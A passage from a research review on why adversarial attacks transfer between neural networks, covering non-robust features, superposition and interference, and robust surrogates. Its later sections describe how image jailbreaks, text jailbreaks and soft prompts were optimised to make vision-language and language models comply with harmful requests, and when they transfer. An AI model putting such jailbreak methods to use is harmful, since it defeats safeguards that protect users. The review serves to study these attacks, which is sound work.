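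Another objection concerns the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs such a feature by adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one. The sum meets the definition because an attacker can reverse it through its useless part. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, but they argue that such features don't explain the experiment's result, because an attack on the useless part would leave the robust pattern in place under the wrong label, and the new network would then fail on normal photographs.

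### From shared features to transfer

If this view is right, attacks should more easily fool architectures that readily learn the features in those attacks. Ilyas and colleagues built a shifted-label set with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. They then measured how often attacks from the ResNet-50 transferred to normally trained networks with the same five architectures. The attacks more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the altered images. Targeted attacks showed the same pattern.

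The test shows that the two measures are correlated, as the hypothesis predicts, but five architectures provide only limited support. Even a perfect match between the two rankings would arise by chance once in 120 tries, and every attack came from the same kind of network. More importantly, an architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 in some relevant way might do well on the first measure and badly on the second, whether or not non-robust features are the reason.

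Models that rely on the same non-robust features can still give different wrong answers to the same adversarial example, although Goodfellow and colleagues predicted from their linear account that the answers would match. Waseda et al. (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, present evidence that the wrong answers differ when models use the non-robust features in an image differently. The shared-feature hypothesis can therefore explain both matching and differing wrong answers, but this makes it harder to refute unless researchers can predict how each model will use a feature.

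### Attacks that carry no useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for attacks that fool one network without using anything other networks have learned. The method minimises

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $f$ is the network under attack and $f_1$ to $f_{10}$ are ten others of the same design. The first term pushes $f$ towards the attacker's label, while the second keeps the other ten on the correct one. At a budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled $f$ on 98.6% of images but transferred to a newly trained network on only 0.8%. Ordinary projected gradient descent fooled $f$ on 99.6% and transferred on 52.1%.

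Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both attacks. A network trained on the ordinary adversarial images classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly, while one trained on the non-transferable images classified 2.5% correctly. The second network had learned the visible content instead, so it gave 75.9% of the test images the shifted label. Even the first network gave the shifted label more often (40.4%) than the correct one, unlike in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. How much a network relies on non-robust features rather than visible content evidently depends on the attack and the training set-up.

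Networks can also be fragile when the data allow a robust classifier. Nakkiran created images that were entirely black or entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A linear classifier can solve this task and resist changes of up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image.

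Engstrom and colleagues agreed that some adversarial examples are bugs, meaning accidents of a particular network, and said they had never meant to claim otherwise. In their view, fixing the bugs would not stop attacks that exploit useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's attacks did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing useful from them, as their hypothesis predicts. This is better evidence than the comparison of five architectures, because Nakkiran changed the attack and kept the architecture the same.

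In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind is. They first repeated the mislabelled-image experiments on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. With Nakkiran's non-transferable attacks, the figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

Next, they attacked a ResNet-50 and measured how much each successful attack changed the average output of four copies trained from different random starting weights. They divided this change by the typical difference between natural images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack affects the copies about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means that it exploits a bug in one network. The share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 was 64.3% at a perturbation budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.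 Exploiting a bug therefore seems to take a smaller perturbation than changing a useful feature.

This measure can't independently prove that shared features cause transfer, because it identifies features by whether an attack carries over to the copies. Crawford and colleagues therefore looked for another difference between the two kinds of attack. They cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the attacked images slightly, as they had the training images. Images from ordinary attacks kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time, but about 86% of those from non-transferable attacks reverted to the correct label.

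The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that small changes to its weights don't raise its loss much. It cut the share of bugs among successful attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average per-pixel change needed to manipulate a useful feature stayed at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. A developer who used only sharpness-aware minimisation would make the network look more robust to very small attacks but leave transferable attacks about as easy to build.

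### Why slightly robust surrogates work better

If an attack mixes widely shared features with one network's quirks, a surrogate that relies less on the quirks should produce attacks that transfer better. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this with targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16/255. Their surrogates were ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training, measured by the overall distance that the training covered. With their most effective loss function for ordinary surrogates, the success rates were, in per cent:

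| Adversarial training of the surrogate | Xception | VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 40.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Distance of 0.1 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Distance of 1 | 56.1 | 62.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Xception is a convolutional network, like VGG-16 and the surrogate. CLIP is a transformer, like ViT, but it was trained to match images with written descriptions instead of sorting them into ImageNet's classes. Targeted attacks had almost always failed, but a little adversarial training made them possible.

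Springer and colleagues also built attacks that imitate another image's whole internal representation, not just its label. These attacks transferred well from slightly robust surrogates and poorly from ordinary ones. The researchers concluded that slightly robust networks use features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, while ordinary networks overlap much less with one another. This complicates the simplest version of the hypothesis, that any two accurate models learn much the same features. They suggest that with too much adversarial training, the surrogate no longer uses many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets use, so transfer declines again.

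*RobustBlack* (2024) found that robust surrogates were worse than ordinary ones for attacking ordinary targets, but Awad and colleagues found them somewhat better. The amount of adversarial training may explain some of the disagreement.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the same rise and fall by the trade-off between a smoother surrogate and less similar gradients, without appealing to features. They attribute the loss of similarity to training on attacked images, which lie away from natural ones. To check this, they changed the training data in four other ways, such as blending images or cutting parts out. All four made the gradients less similar and the attacks less transferable.

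The explanations are compatible, since a surrogate that learns from different data would probably learn different features. Zhang and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimisation produces good surrogates, which fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that it removes bugs and keeps useful features.

### Whether the features belong to the data

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as patterns in the data. If so, these features should also be useful to models that learn from the same images in other ways. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three methods that learn without labels. One learns to match altered versions of the same image, another fills in hidden patches and the third removes added noise.

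They trained models on images rebuilt from a robust network and from an ordinary one, as described above. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict the labels from each model's representation, compared with the same kind of model trained on natural images. On CIFAR-10, models trained on the robust network's images kept at least 79% of the natural-image model's accuracy with every training method, including ordinary training with labels. Models trained on the ordinary network's images kept only 31% with the worst-performing method.

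Attacks also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between a ResNet-50 trained with labels and one trained without them. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method and "not real features".

This is strong evidence against the idea that the data alone determine which fragile features a model learns, but much weaker evidence against shared features as an explanation of transfer, because attacks failed to transfer where the features weren't useful. Models with the same pretraining might then share more weaknesses than models that share only an architecture. Attacks can still transfer between models with different pretraining. Springer and colleagues' attacks worked on CLIP, which learned without ImageNet's labels, although they needed a robust surrogate and a large budget.

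Li and colleagues also retested the claim that rebuilt images can make a network robust. They used AutoAttack, a more reliable collection of attacks, at a budget of 4/255. A network trained with labels on images rebuilt from a robust network classified only about 12% of attacked images correctly, and models trained without labels did even worse. They inferred that fragile data can't be the only cause and that models must have weaknesses of their own.

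Crawford and colleagues found the same lack of robustness but explained it differently. At a perturbation size of 8/255, their network trained on rebuilt images was right 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. If bugs were responsible, most of the successful attacks should have had scores near 0, but only 9.6% scored below 0.1. The rebuilt images apparently still contained non-robust features, and the new network learned them. This explanation answers Li and colleagues' objection, but it also implies that the original experiment did not fully remove non-robust features.

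### Fragile parts of visible patterns

The features may be hard to separate partly because they come from the same parts of an image. People usually can't make sense of non-robust features on their own. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes them as noise-like patterns and compares what two classifiers respond to in medical scans of organs. The responses of the adversarially trained classifier followed the anatomy and stayed stable under attack, while those of the ordinary classifier changed easily.

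Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many of these patterns are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than separate artefacts unrelated to anything visible. To test this, they trained classifiers on images that looked mislabelled, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the classifiers on images rebuilt from robust networks, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers should have done no better than chance.

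On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the classifiers trained on random labels scored 21% to 23%. Those trained on shifted labels, which don't have the leak Goh identified, scored 11% to 14%. The effect was clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11% and the shifted-label classifiers scored 22% to 24%.

These results support entanglement, but the test assumes that the rebuilt images contain only robust features. A later finding by Crawford and colleagues suggests that the images also contain non-robust features, which may account for some of the accuracy above chance. If the rebuilding process carried these over even though it used only the robust network's representation as its guide, that suggests the two kinds of feature are at least hard to separate.

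If fragile features are parts of visible features, removing them from the data could also damage features that people want a classifier to use. Crawford and colleagues argue that the dataset doesn't uniquely define a model's features, because they also depend on how the model processes its input. Some of the fragility might then arise inside the network, for example through superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions.

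## The view that features interfere inside compressed representations

A representation made of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles. If a network stores seven features in those two numbers, their directions must overlap, and changing one feature disturbs the readings of the others. Researchers call this overlapping storage superposition and the disturbance interference.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values and then rebuild it. When five features were usually all present, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon, because overlap between directions causes little error if the features rarely appear together.

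### Seven directions in two dimensions

Seven classes can be drawn as seven arrows of length 1 on a sheet of paper, all starting from one point and evenly spaced, so that neighbouring arrows are about 51 degrees apart. A representation is a point on the sheet, and the network's reading for a class is how far that point lies along the class's arrow.

In general, if feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the representation is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. The reading for feature $j$ is

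$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation and the sum is the interference. The overlap $v_j^\top v_i$ is 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. On the wheel, each arrow has an overlap of 0.62 with its two neighbours, −0.22 with the next two and −0.90 with the two on the far side. If only class 1 is present, with strength 1, the readouts for classes 2 and 7 are both 0.62 even though neither is present. The network still answers correctly, because the readout for class 1 is 1. But an attacker can add a little of many features, chosen so that their interference adds up in the same direction.

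### How interference determines the best attack

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) use this interference to explain why attacks work and why they transfer. Correlations in the data constrain how a network arranges its features. That arrangement determines how the features interfere, and so which perturbations work. Networks trained on similar data should therefore develop similar arrangements and be vulnerable to the same attacks.

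They tested this on an artificial task where they could recompute the correct answer after every attack. Each input holds one or more numbers between 0 and 1 for each class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input $x$ into a short representation, $h = W_e x$, and computes the class scores from it, $z = W_d h$. The network reads class $c$ along the direction $w_c$, which is row $c$ of $W_d$.

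Suppose the correct class is $j$ and the attacker wants the answer $k$. The attacker has to raise the margin between the two scores:

$$z_k - z_j = (w_k - w_j)^\top h$$

Adding δ to the input moves $h$ by $W_e\delta$, so the margin changes by

$$(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e\,\delta = g^\top \delta, \qquad g = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The product $g^\top\delta$ equals the length of $g$ times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker can't change $g$ and can make δ no longer than ε, so the best option is to point δ in the same direction as $g$:

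$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)}{\lVert W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)\rVert_2}$$

In the trained networks, each input number moved the representation in nearly the same direction that the network used to read that number's class. The best attack therefore changes the inputs of every class in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$, even if the class is unrelated to $j$ or $k$.

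The wheel shows how much this helps an attacker. Suppose the input has a value of 0.7 for class 1 and 0.5 for each of the other six. The equal parts cancel because the arrows are evenly spaced, which leaves a score of 0.2 for class 1 and 0.125 for class 2. An attack with an overall size of 0.046 makes the two scores equal. It lowers class 1's input value and raises class 2's by only 0.011 each, and makes its largest changes, of 0.024, to classes 3 and 7. The input still favors class 1 by 0.689 to 0.511, but with a slightly larger attack the network outputs class 2. If every class had its own dimension, the attack would need a size of 0.141, which would make the input values for the two classes equal.

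Turning the whole wheel changes every number in the representation but none of the overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues proved that such a turn leaves the best attack unchanged. If a second network's directions are those of the first after a rotation or reflection $Q$, then $Q^\top Q = I$ and

$$(QW_e)^\top (Qw_k - Qw_j) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_k - w_j) = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

Two networks can thus share their best attacks even if their representations look unrelated when compared number by number. But having the same number of dimensions doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, two networks might both represent classes 1 and 2 at right angles in a plane. If class 3 lies midway between them, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change class 3's inputs. If class 3 lies midway between class 1 and the opposite of class 2, the same attack changes class 3's inputs more than those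 of either other class.

The formula for δ* holds for any network of this linear form, with or without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula can't by itself establish superposition as the source of the weakness. The evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

### Tests in networks with known features

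Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched the formula. Their average cosine similarity with δ* was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions scored zero. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because $g$ is the gradient of the margin in a linear network, so an attack that follows gradients was almost bound to find a similar direction. Attacks without access to gradients are more informative. In the largest networks, a method that estimates the gradient by trying small changes reached a similarity of 0.79, and one that uses only the network's scores reached 0.55.

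Stevinson and colleagues studied transfer by training ten networks from different random starting weights under each of three conditions and comparing all 45 pairs within each condition. In the first condition, the inputs varied independently. In the second, the inputs of one class tended to be active together with those of a partner class. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbouring classes tended to be active together.

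| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangements (six classes, two dimensions) | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5 |
| Between pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33 |
| Around a ring | 0.92 | 98 |

The similarity score is the correlation between two networks' lists of overlaps. The low transfer rate in the first row matters as much as the high rate in the last. The networks in the first row learned the same task from the same kind of data, but the data allowed different arrangements of the classes, and attacks rarely transferred between the networks.

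But the experiment doesn't fully separate interference from shared fragile features. When classes tend to be active together, evidence for one class also helps to predict its neighbours. The correlations therefore give the networks both a shared predictive pattern and a shared arrangement. Weak correlations may also have little effect in bigger networks. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, pairing the classes raised the similarity only from 0.17 to 0.25.

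The next test was to remove the superposition. With as many dimensions as classes, the networks gave each class a direction at right angles to the others, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct one. Stevinson and colleagues then varied the crowding and measured the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under an attack of size 0.2:

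| Size of the representation | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The number of classes can't explain these results, though extra classes might make a task more fragile for other reasons. Networks with eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1% accuracy, while those with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2%. The researchers also forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

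Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in this artificial task. For real image classifiers, the evidence that shared interference lets attacks carry over is indirect.

### Tests in image classifiers

In a vision transformer, many non-linear layers separate the pixels from the class scores, so the formula no longer gives the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues asked whether interference in the final layer leaves a visible pattern in attacks. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores and attacked the networks at a budget of 2/255. For each successful attack, they compared two lists. The first, computed from the final layer's weights alone, shows each class's overlap with the direction from the correct class to the wrong one. The second shows how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score. They left out the correct class and the wrong one because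 any successful attack must affect both.

One attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average correlation between the lists was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck, 0.81 with three dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. In ResNet-50 networks, the correlation also fell, from 0.80 to 0.33, while ordinary accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, so a loss of accuracy doesn't explain the drop.

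Some of this correlation is unavoidable. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, the network computes all ten scores from the same two numbers, so an attack can hardly raise one score without moving the others in a pattern set by the weights. The correlation shows that interference shapes an attack's side effects, but not that interference made the attack possible.

A separate measurement suggests that interference in the final layer often wasn't the main weakness in these networks. As the bottleneck widened from two dimensions to ten, ordinary accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with width, from 50.2% to 77.2%, and Stevinson and colleagues read this as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The average overlap between classes also fell, from 0.61 to 0.12, yet the share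 of correct answers that the attack destroyed went up slightly, from 80% to 85%. In the artificial task, giving each class its own dimension had stopped the attacks completely, so the vision transformers must have had other weaknesses, perhaps including interference in earlier layers.

Crowding can arise without a deliberate bottleneck. Weight decay, a routine training penalty on large weights, had a similar effect on vision transformers whose final representation holds 384 numbers. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions that captured 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

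Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. A network that gives every word a full-length direction and filters out the interference needs a total squared weight of about 10,000. A network with 1,000 dimensions that uses the overlap between related words to help reconstruct them needs a total of only about 1,000, so a penalty on large weights favours it. Interference is then partly useful. For example, the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas".

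Stevinson and colleagues expected features that often occur together to move apart and avoid interference. Paired classes in the artificial task did settle at right angles, but related words ended up close together, as did similar classes such as cats and dogs in the vision transformers. This complicates the first step of the account, but transfer depends less on which way correlations push the features than on whether they push them the same way in every network.

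Separately trained vision transformers mostly arranged their features in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the feature overlaps in different networks had a correlation of at least 0.80 at every bottleneck width. This shared arrangement disappeared when training started from a transformer pretrained on about 14 million images. The fine-tuned networks classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly and spaced the ten classes about equally, but the order of the classes changed from one run to the next. If interference in the final layer drives transfer, attacks should transfer less well between these networks than between those trained from scratch. Measuring this would be a stringent test of the account, and the result would have practical value because many developers start from pretrained networks.

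### Whether robust networks have less superposition

If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks became more than three times as vulnerable when superposition formed. Adversarial training reduced the superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as large as the input. They also suggested that attacks might transfer if correlations shape how features are arranged, but were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition matters in practice.

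Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability. Adversarial training lowered superposition, and in the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had twice as much average interference as the robust one. The amount of superposition did not fully explain vulnerability, however, because vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

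Researchers cannot directly count the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to reconstruct a representation from a few active features out of a large learned set. More crowding among features should make the reconstruction less accurate. With the number of active features held fixed, the error was lower for more robust classifiers. Attacks also activated additional features. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

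Gorton and Lewis could think of nothing except reduced superposition that would lower the rebuilding error, but Shi and colleagues object that possible confounds remain untested. For instance, a robust network might discard fine texture, which would leave less to rebuild regardless of how its features overlapped. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed, so their ResNet-18 evidence covers only the other direction, from robustness to superposition.

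Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different answer with a different measure. They also trained sparse autoencoders, computed each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation, and defined the effective number of features as

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give $F = 4$. If one feature has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2. The paper's measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

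Adversarial training as much as doubled this number in tasks with two classes and reduced it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues concluded that robust networks gain features when they have spare capacity and lose them when they don't.

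This shows that more robustness doesn't always mean less superposition. It doesn't directly contradict Gorton and Lewis's result, because ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10 and leaves a ResNet-18 with less spare capacity. Interference could still be harmful, since a network could add features while arranging them so that they interfere less harmfully. $F$ measures how activation is spread over features, but not which ones overlap. It also depends on the quality of the autoencoder, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it for comparisons, not as a literal count.

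### Linearity, fragile features and the limits of the evidence

Stevinson and colleagues present their account as an addition to the older explanations. In their view, near-linear responses let an attacker find damaging directions by following gradients, and superposition determines which directions those are. This fills a gap in the linear account, which does little to explain why different networks are sensitive to the same directions.

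The interference view differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues, who treat a non-robust feature as a pattern in the data. If interference is the problem, the same feature could be robust in one network, where its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile in another, where it overlaps with them. This fits Crawford and colleagues' argument that a dataset doesn't uniquely determine a model's features.

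*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to join the two views. In a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones, which left fewer features to share the representation. But the design made this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack budget grew with the size of the whole input, so an attack could be several times larger than any weak feature.

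Gorton and Lewis use interference to explain the experiment in which a network trained on images that looked mislabelled learned to recognise real cats from perturbations alone. They suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are themselves useful for classification. This requires the features that interfere with "cat" to also help identify real cats, which would be true if networks store related features close together. The two accounts would then describe the same perturbations, one in terms of the labels they predict and the other in terms of how the network stores features.

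So far the experiments show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Most of the evidence also comes from small networks, or from the final layer, where researchers can identify the features from the class labels. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how much the mechanism matters in deep networks generally. Networks do commonly have more features than dimensions. A ResNet-18 scores 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096. If interference between such features causes much of the vulnerability, a developer could try to rearrange them without changing the training data, although giving each one its own dimension would take a much wider network.

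## Whether transfer depends on shared functions or shared representations

An explanation of why attacks transfer should also predict when they don't. Networks trained on similar data learn similar functions, meaning they give similar outputs for the same inputs, but they may represent those inputs very differently. If transfer requires only similar functions, an attack can transfer between models whose representations look unrelated. If it also requires similar representations, scrambling a model's representations might protect it.

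### Image jailbreaks that failed to transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to build images that would jailbreak models they hadn't attacked. Most of their models had three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into a representation, a small network called a projector that converts this representation into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model, which writes the answer. They adjusted one image by gradient descent until the attacked model gave harmful answers to many different requests.

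Images made to jailbreak a single vision-language model worked on all 30 models attacked this way, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. Attacking eight models at once, which usually improves transfer between image classifiers, produced an image that jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

Only near-copies of a model shared any of its weakness. In one test, four models started from identical weights, and three then trained on extra data. An image built on the first model raised the other three's harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the first model. In another test, two more passes through the same training data made a model almost immune to an image built on its earlier version. Images built on eight near-copies of a target reached almost the maximum score, except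 when the target's projector had first gone through a separate stage of training.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that the attacker had too many images to choose from. A text jailbreak of 20 tokens, each chosen from up to 160,000, allows about $10^{104}$ combinations, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels allows about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. Among that many images, gradient descent can easily find one that exploits the peculiarities of eight particular models. This would also explain why jailbreaking eight models took no longer than jailbreaking one.

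### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that input attacks, which change what a model receives, can transfer, but that representation attacks, which change the numbers at one of a model's internal layers, transfer only if the models' internal coordinates line up.

Their proof starts with a network that turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and reads a score from it with weights $w$:

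$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

A second network holds the same information in rotated coordinates. If $Q$ is the rotation, its representation and weights are

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w$$

and its score is $w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$. The two networks agree on every possible input, including altered ones, so an input attack does exactly the same damage to both. A representation attack adds δ to the internal numbers instead. This changes the first network's score by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$.

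For example, suppose the first network stores (0.3, 0.8) and uses the first number as its score. Subtracting 0.5 from that number lowers the score from 0.3 to −0.2. The second network's representations are all rotated by 90 degrees, so it stores (0.8, −0.3) and uses the second number with its sign reversed, which again gives 0.3. Subtracting 0.5 from its first number doesn't change the score.

The most damaging representation attack of a given size points along $w$. The share of its damage that carries over to the second network is

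$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. If the rotation is random, the copy is equally likely to point towards $w$ or away from it, so $R$ averages 0. The variance is $1/H$, because a direction in $H$ dimensions consists of $H$ numbers whose squares add up to 1, and $R$ behaves like one of those numbers. With $H$ = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. The attack typically has less than 2% of its original effect, and half the time it pushes the score the wrong way. According to the bound that Gupta and colleagues derive, the chance that the effect is even a tenth as large, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

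An attacker who knew $Q$ could correct for it and do the full damage by adding $Q^{-1}\delta$. Researchers who steer language models by adding a direction to their representations face the same problem when they move a direction from one model to another. *PRISM* (2026) first fits a linear map between the two models' representations of harmless inputs. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that directions from two smaller Llama 3 models could steer the 8-billion-parameter version, usually with effects similar to those of the larger model's own directions.

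The proof's conclusion about input attacks is true by construction, since networks that agree on every input must fail on the same ones. Real networks agree mainly on natural inputs, and the proof does not explain why they should also agree on altered ones. Nakkiran's attacks, for example, fooled one network while ten others of the same design still answered correctly. Saying that attacks transfer because models share a function therefore nearly restates that they transfer, without explaining why separately trained networks respond alike to images unlike their training data.

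### Tests in trained models

To see whether real models behave this way, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. When they changed the pixels, the attack worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they hadn't used to build it. When they changed an internal layer, the attack fooled the networks used to build it but rarely any others. Changes to the first layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because networks differ less there.

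The budgets in this experiment ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 per value. If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget was about eight times the common 8/255, so some of the pixel attacks may have transferred because their changes to the image visibly resembled the chosen class.

For language models, the representation attack was a soft prompt: 80 learned lists of numbers that enter the model where words normally would but don't correspond to any words. Gupta and colleagues tested eight models in three groups, and the models in each group had representations of equal length. Soft prompts that made one model comply with harmful requests almost always failed on the others.

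They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saved it at several points, which gave 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, often with no loss of effect. On average, two of the models' representations of the same text had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. The proof predicts this transfer, but the related models also resemble each other in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that matching coordinates alone caused it. The soft prompts' success also varied widely with the random seed, even on the attacked model itself.

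The vision-language models allow a more direct comparison. Gupta and colleagues took 16 models from the collection that had resisted image jailbreaks and attacked them with text instead. They built each text jailbreak on two models and tested it on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference. So the image attacks can't have failed simply because these models have too little in common for any jailbreak to transfer.

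### Why an image can act like an internal change

The language model in such a system receives the projector's output rather than pixels, and each system trains its own projector. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat an image as a change to the language model's internal representation. When they compared systems on 100 images, no two had similar coordinates just after the projector, but systems with the same language model had very similar coordinates by its final layer. They also optimised attacks directly on the language model's input, skipping the vision encoder and projector. These attacks did transfer, which suggests that the projectors were the obstacle.

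This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' results well. Sharing a vision encoder or a language model didn't help attacks transfer because the projectors still differed. The near-copies started with identical projectors and diverged with further training. The separate training stage gave one of them a different starting point.

An image is still an input to the whole system, and two systems that computed the same function from pixels to text would share every image attack. Calling an image attack a representation attack therefore doesn't predict that it will fail to transfer, unless separate evidence shows that the systems' projectors respond to it differently. Some image attacks do transfer. Liu and colleagues' altered images changed how commercial chatbots described objects, and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a single jailbreak image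 that succeeded 32.26% of the time on average against commercial models. Its method discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which supports the older suggestion that the original attacks had too much freedom. That explanation is compatible with the one based on mismatched projectors, because an attacker with less freedom may have to use patterns that different projectors handle alike. Mismatched projectors are still not a reliable defence against image attacks.

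Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that they didn't test models that process images and text together from the start. They also don't claim that representation attacks can transfer only when coordinates match. If larger models are converging on similar representations, as some researchers argue, such attacks might become easier to reuse.

### What a rotation leaves unchanged

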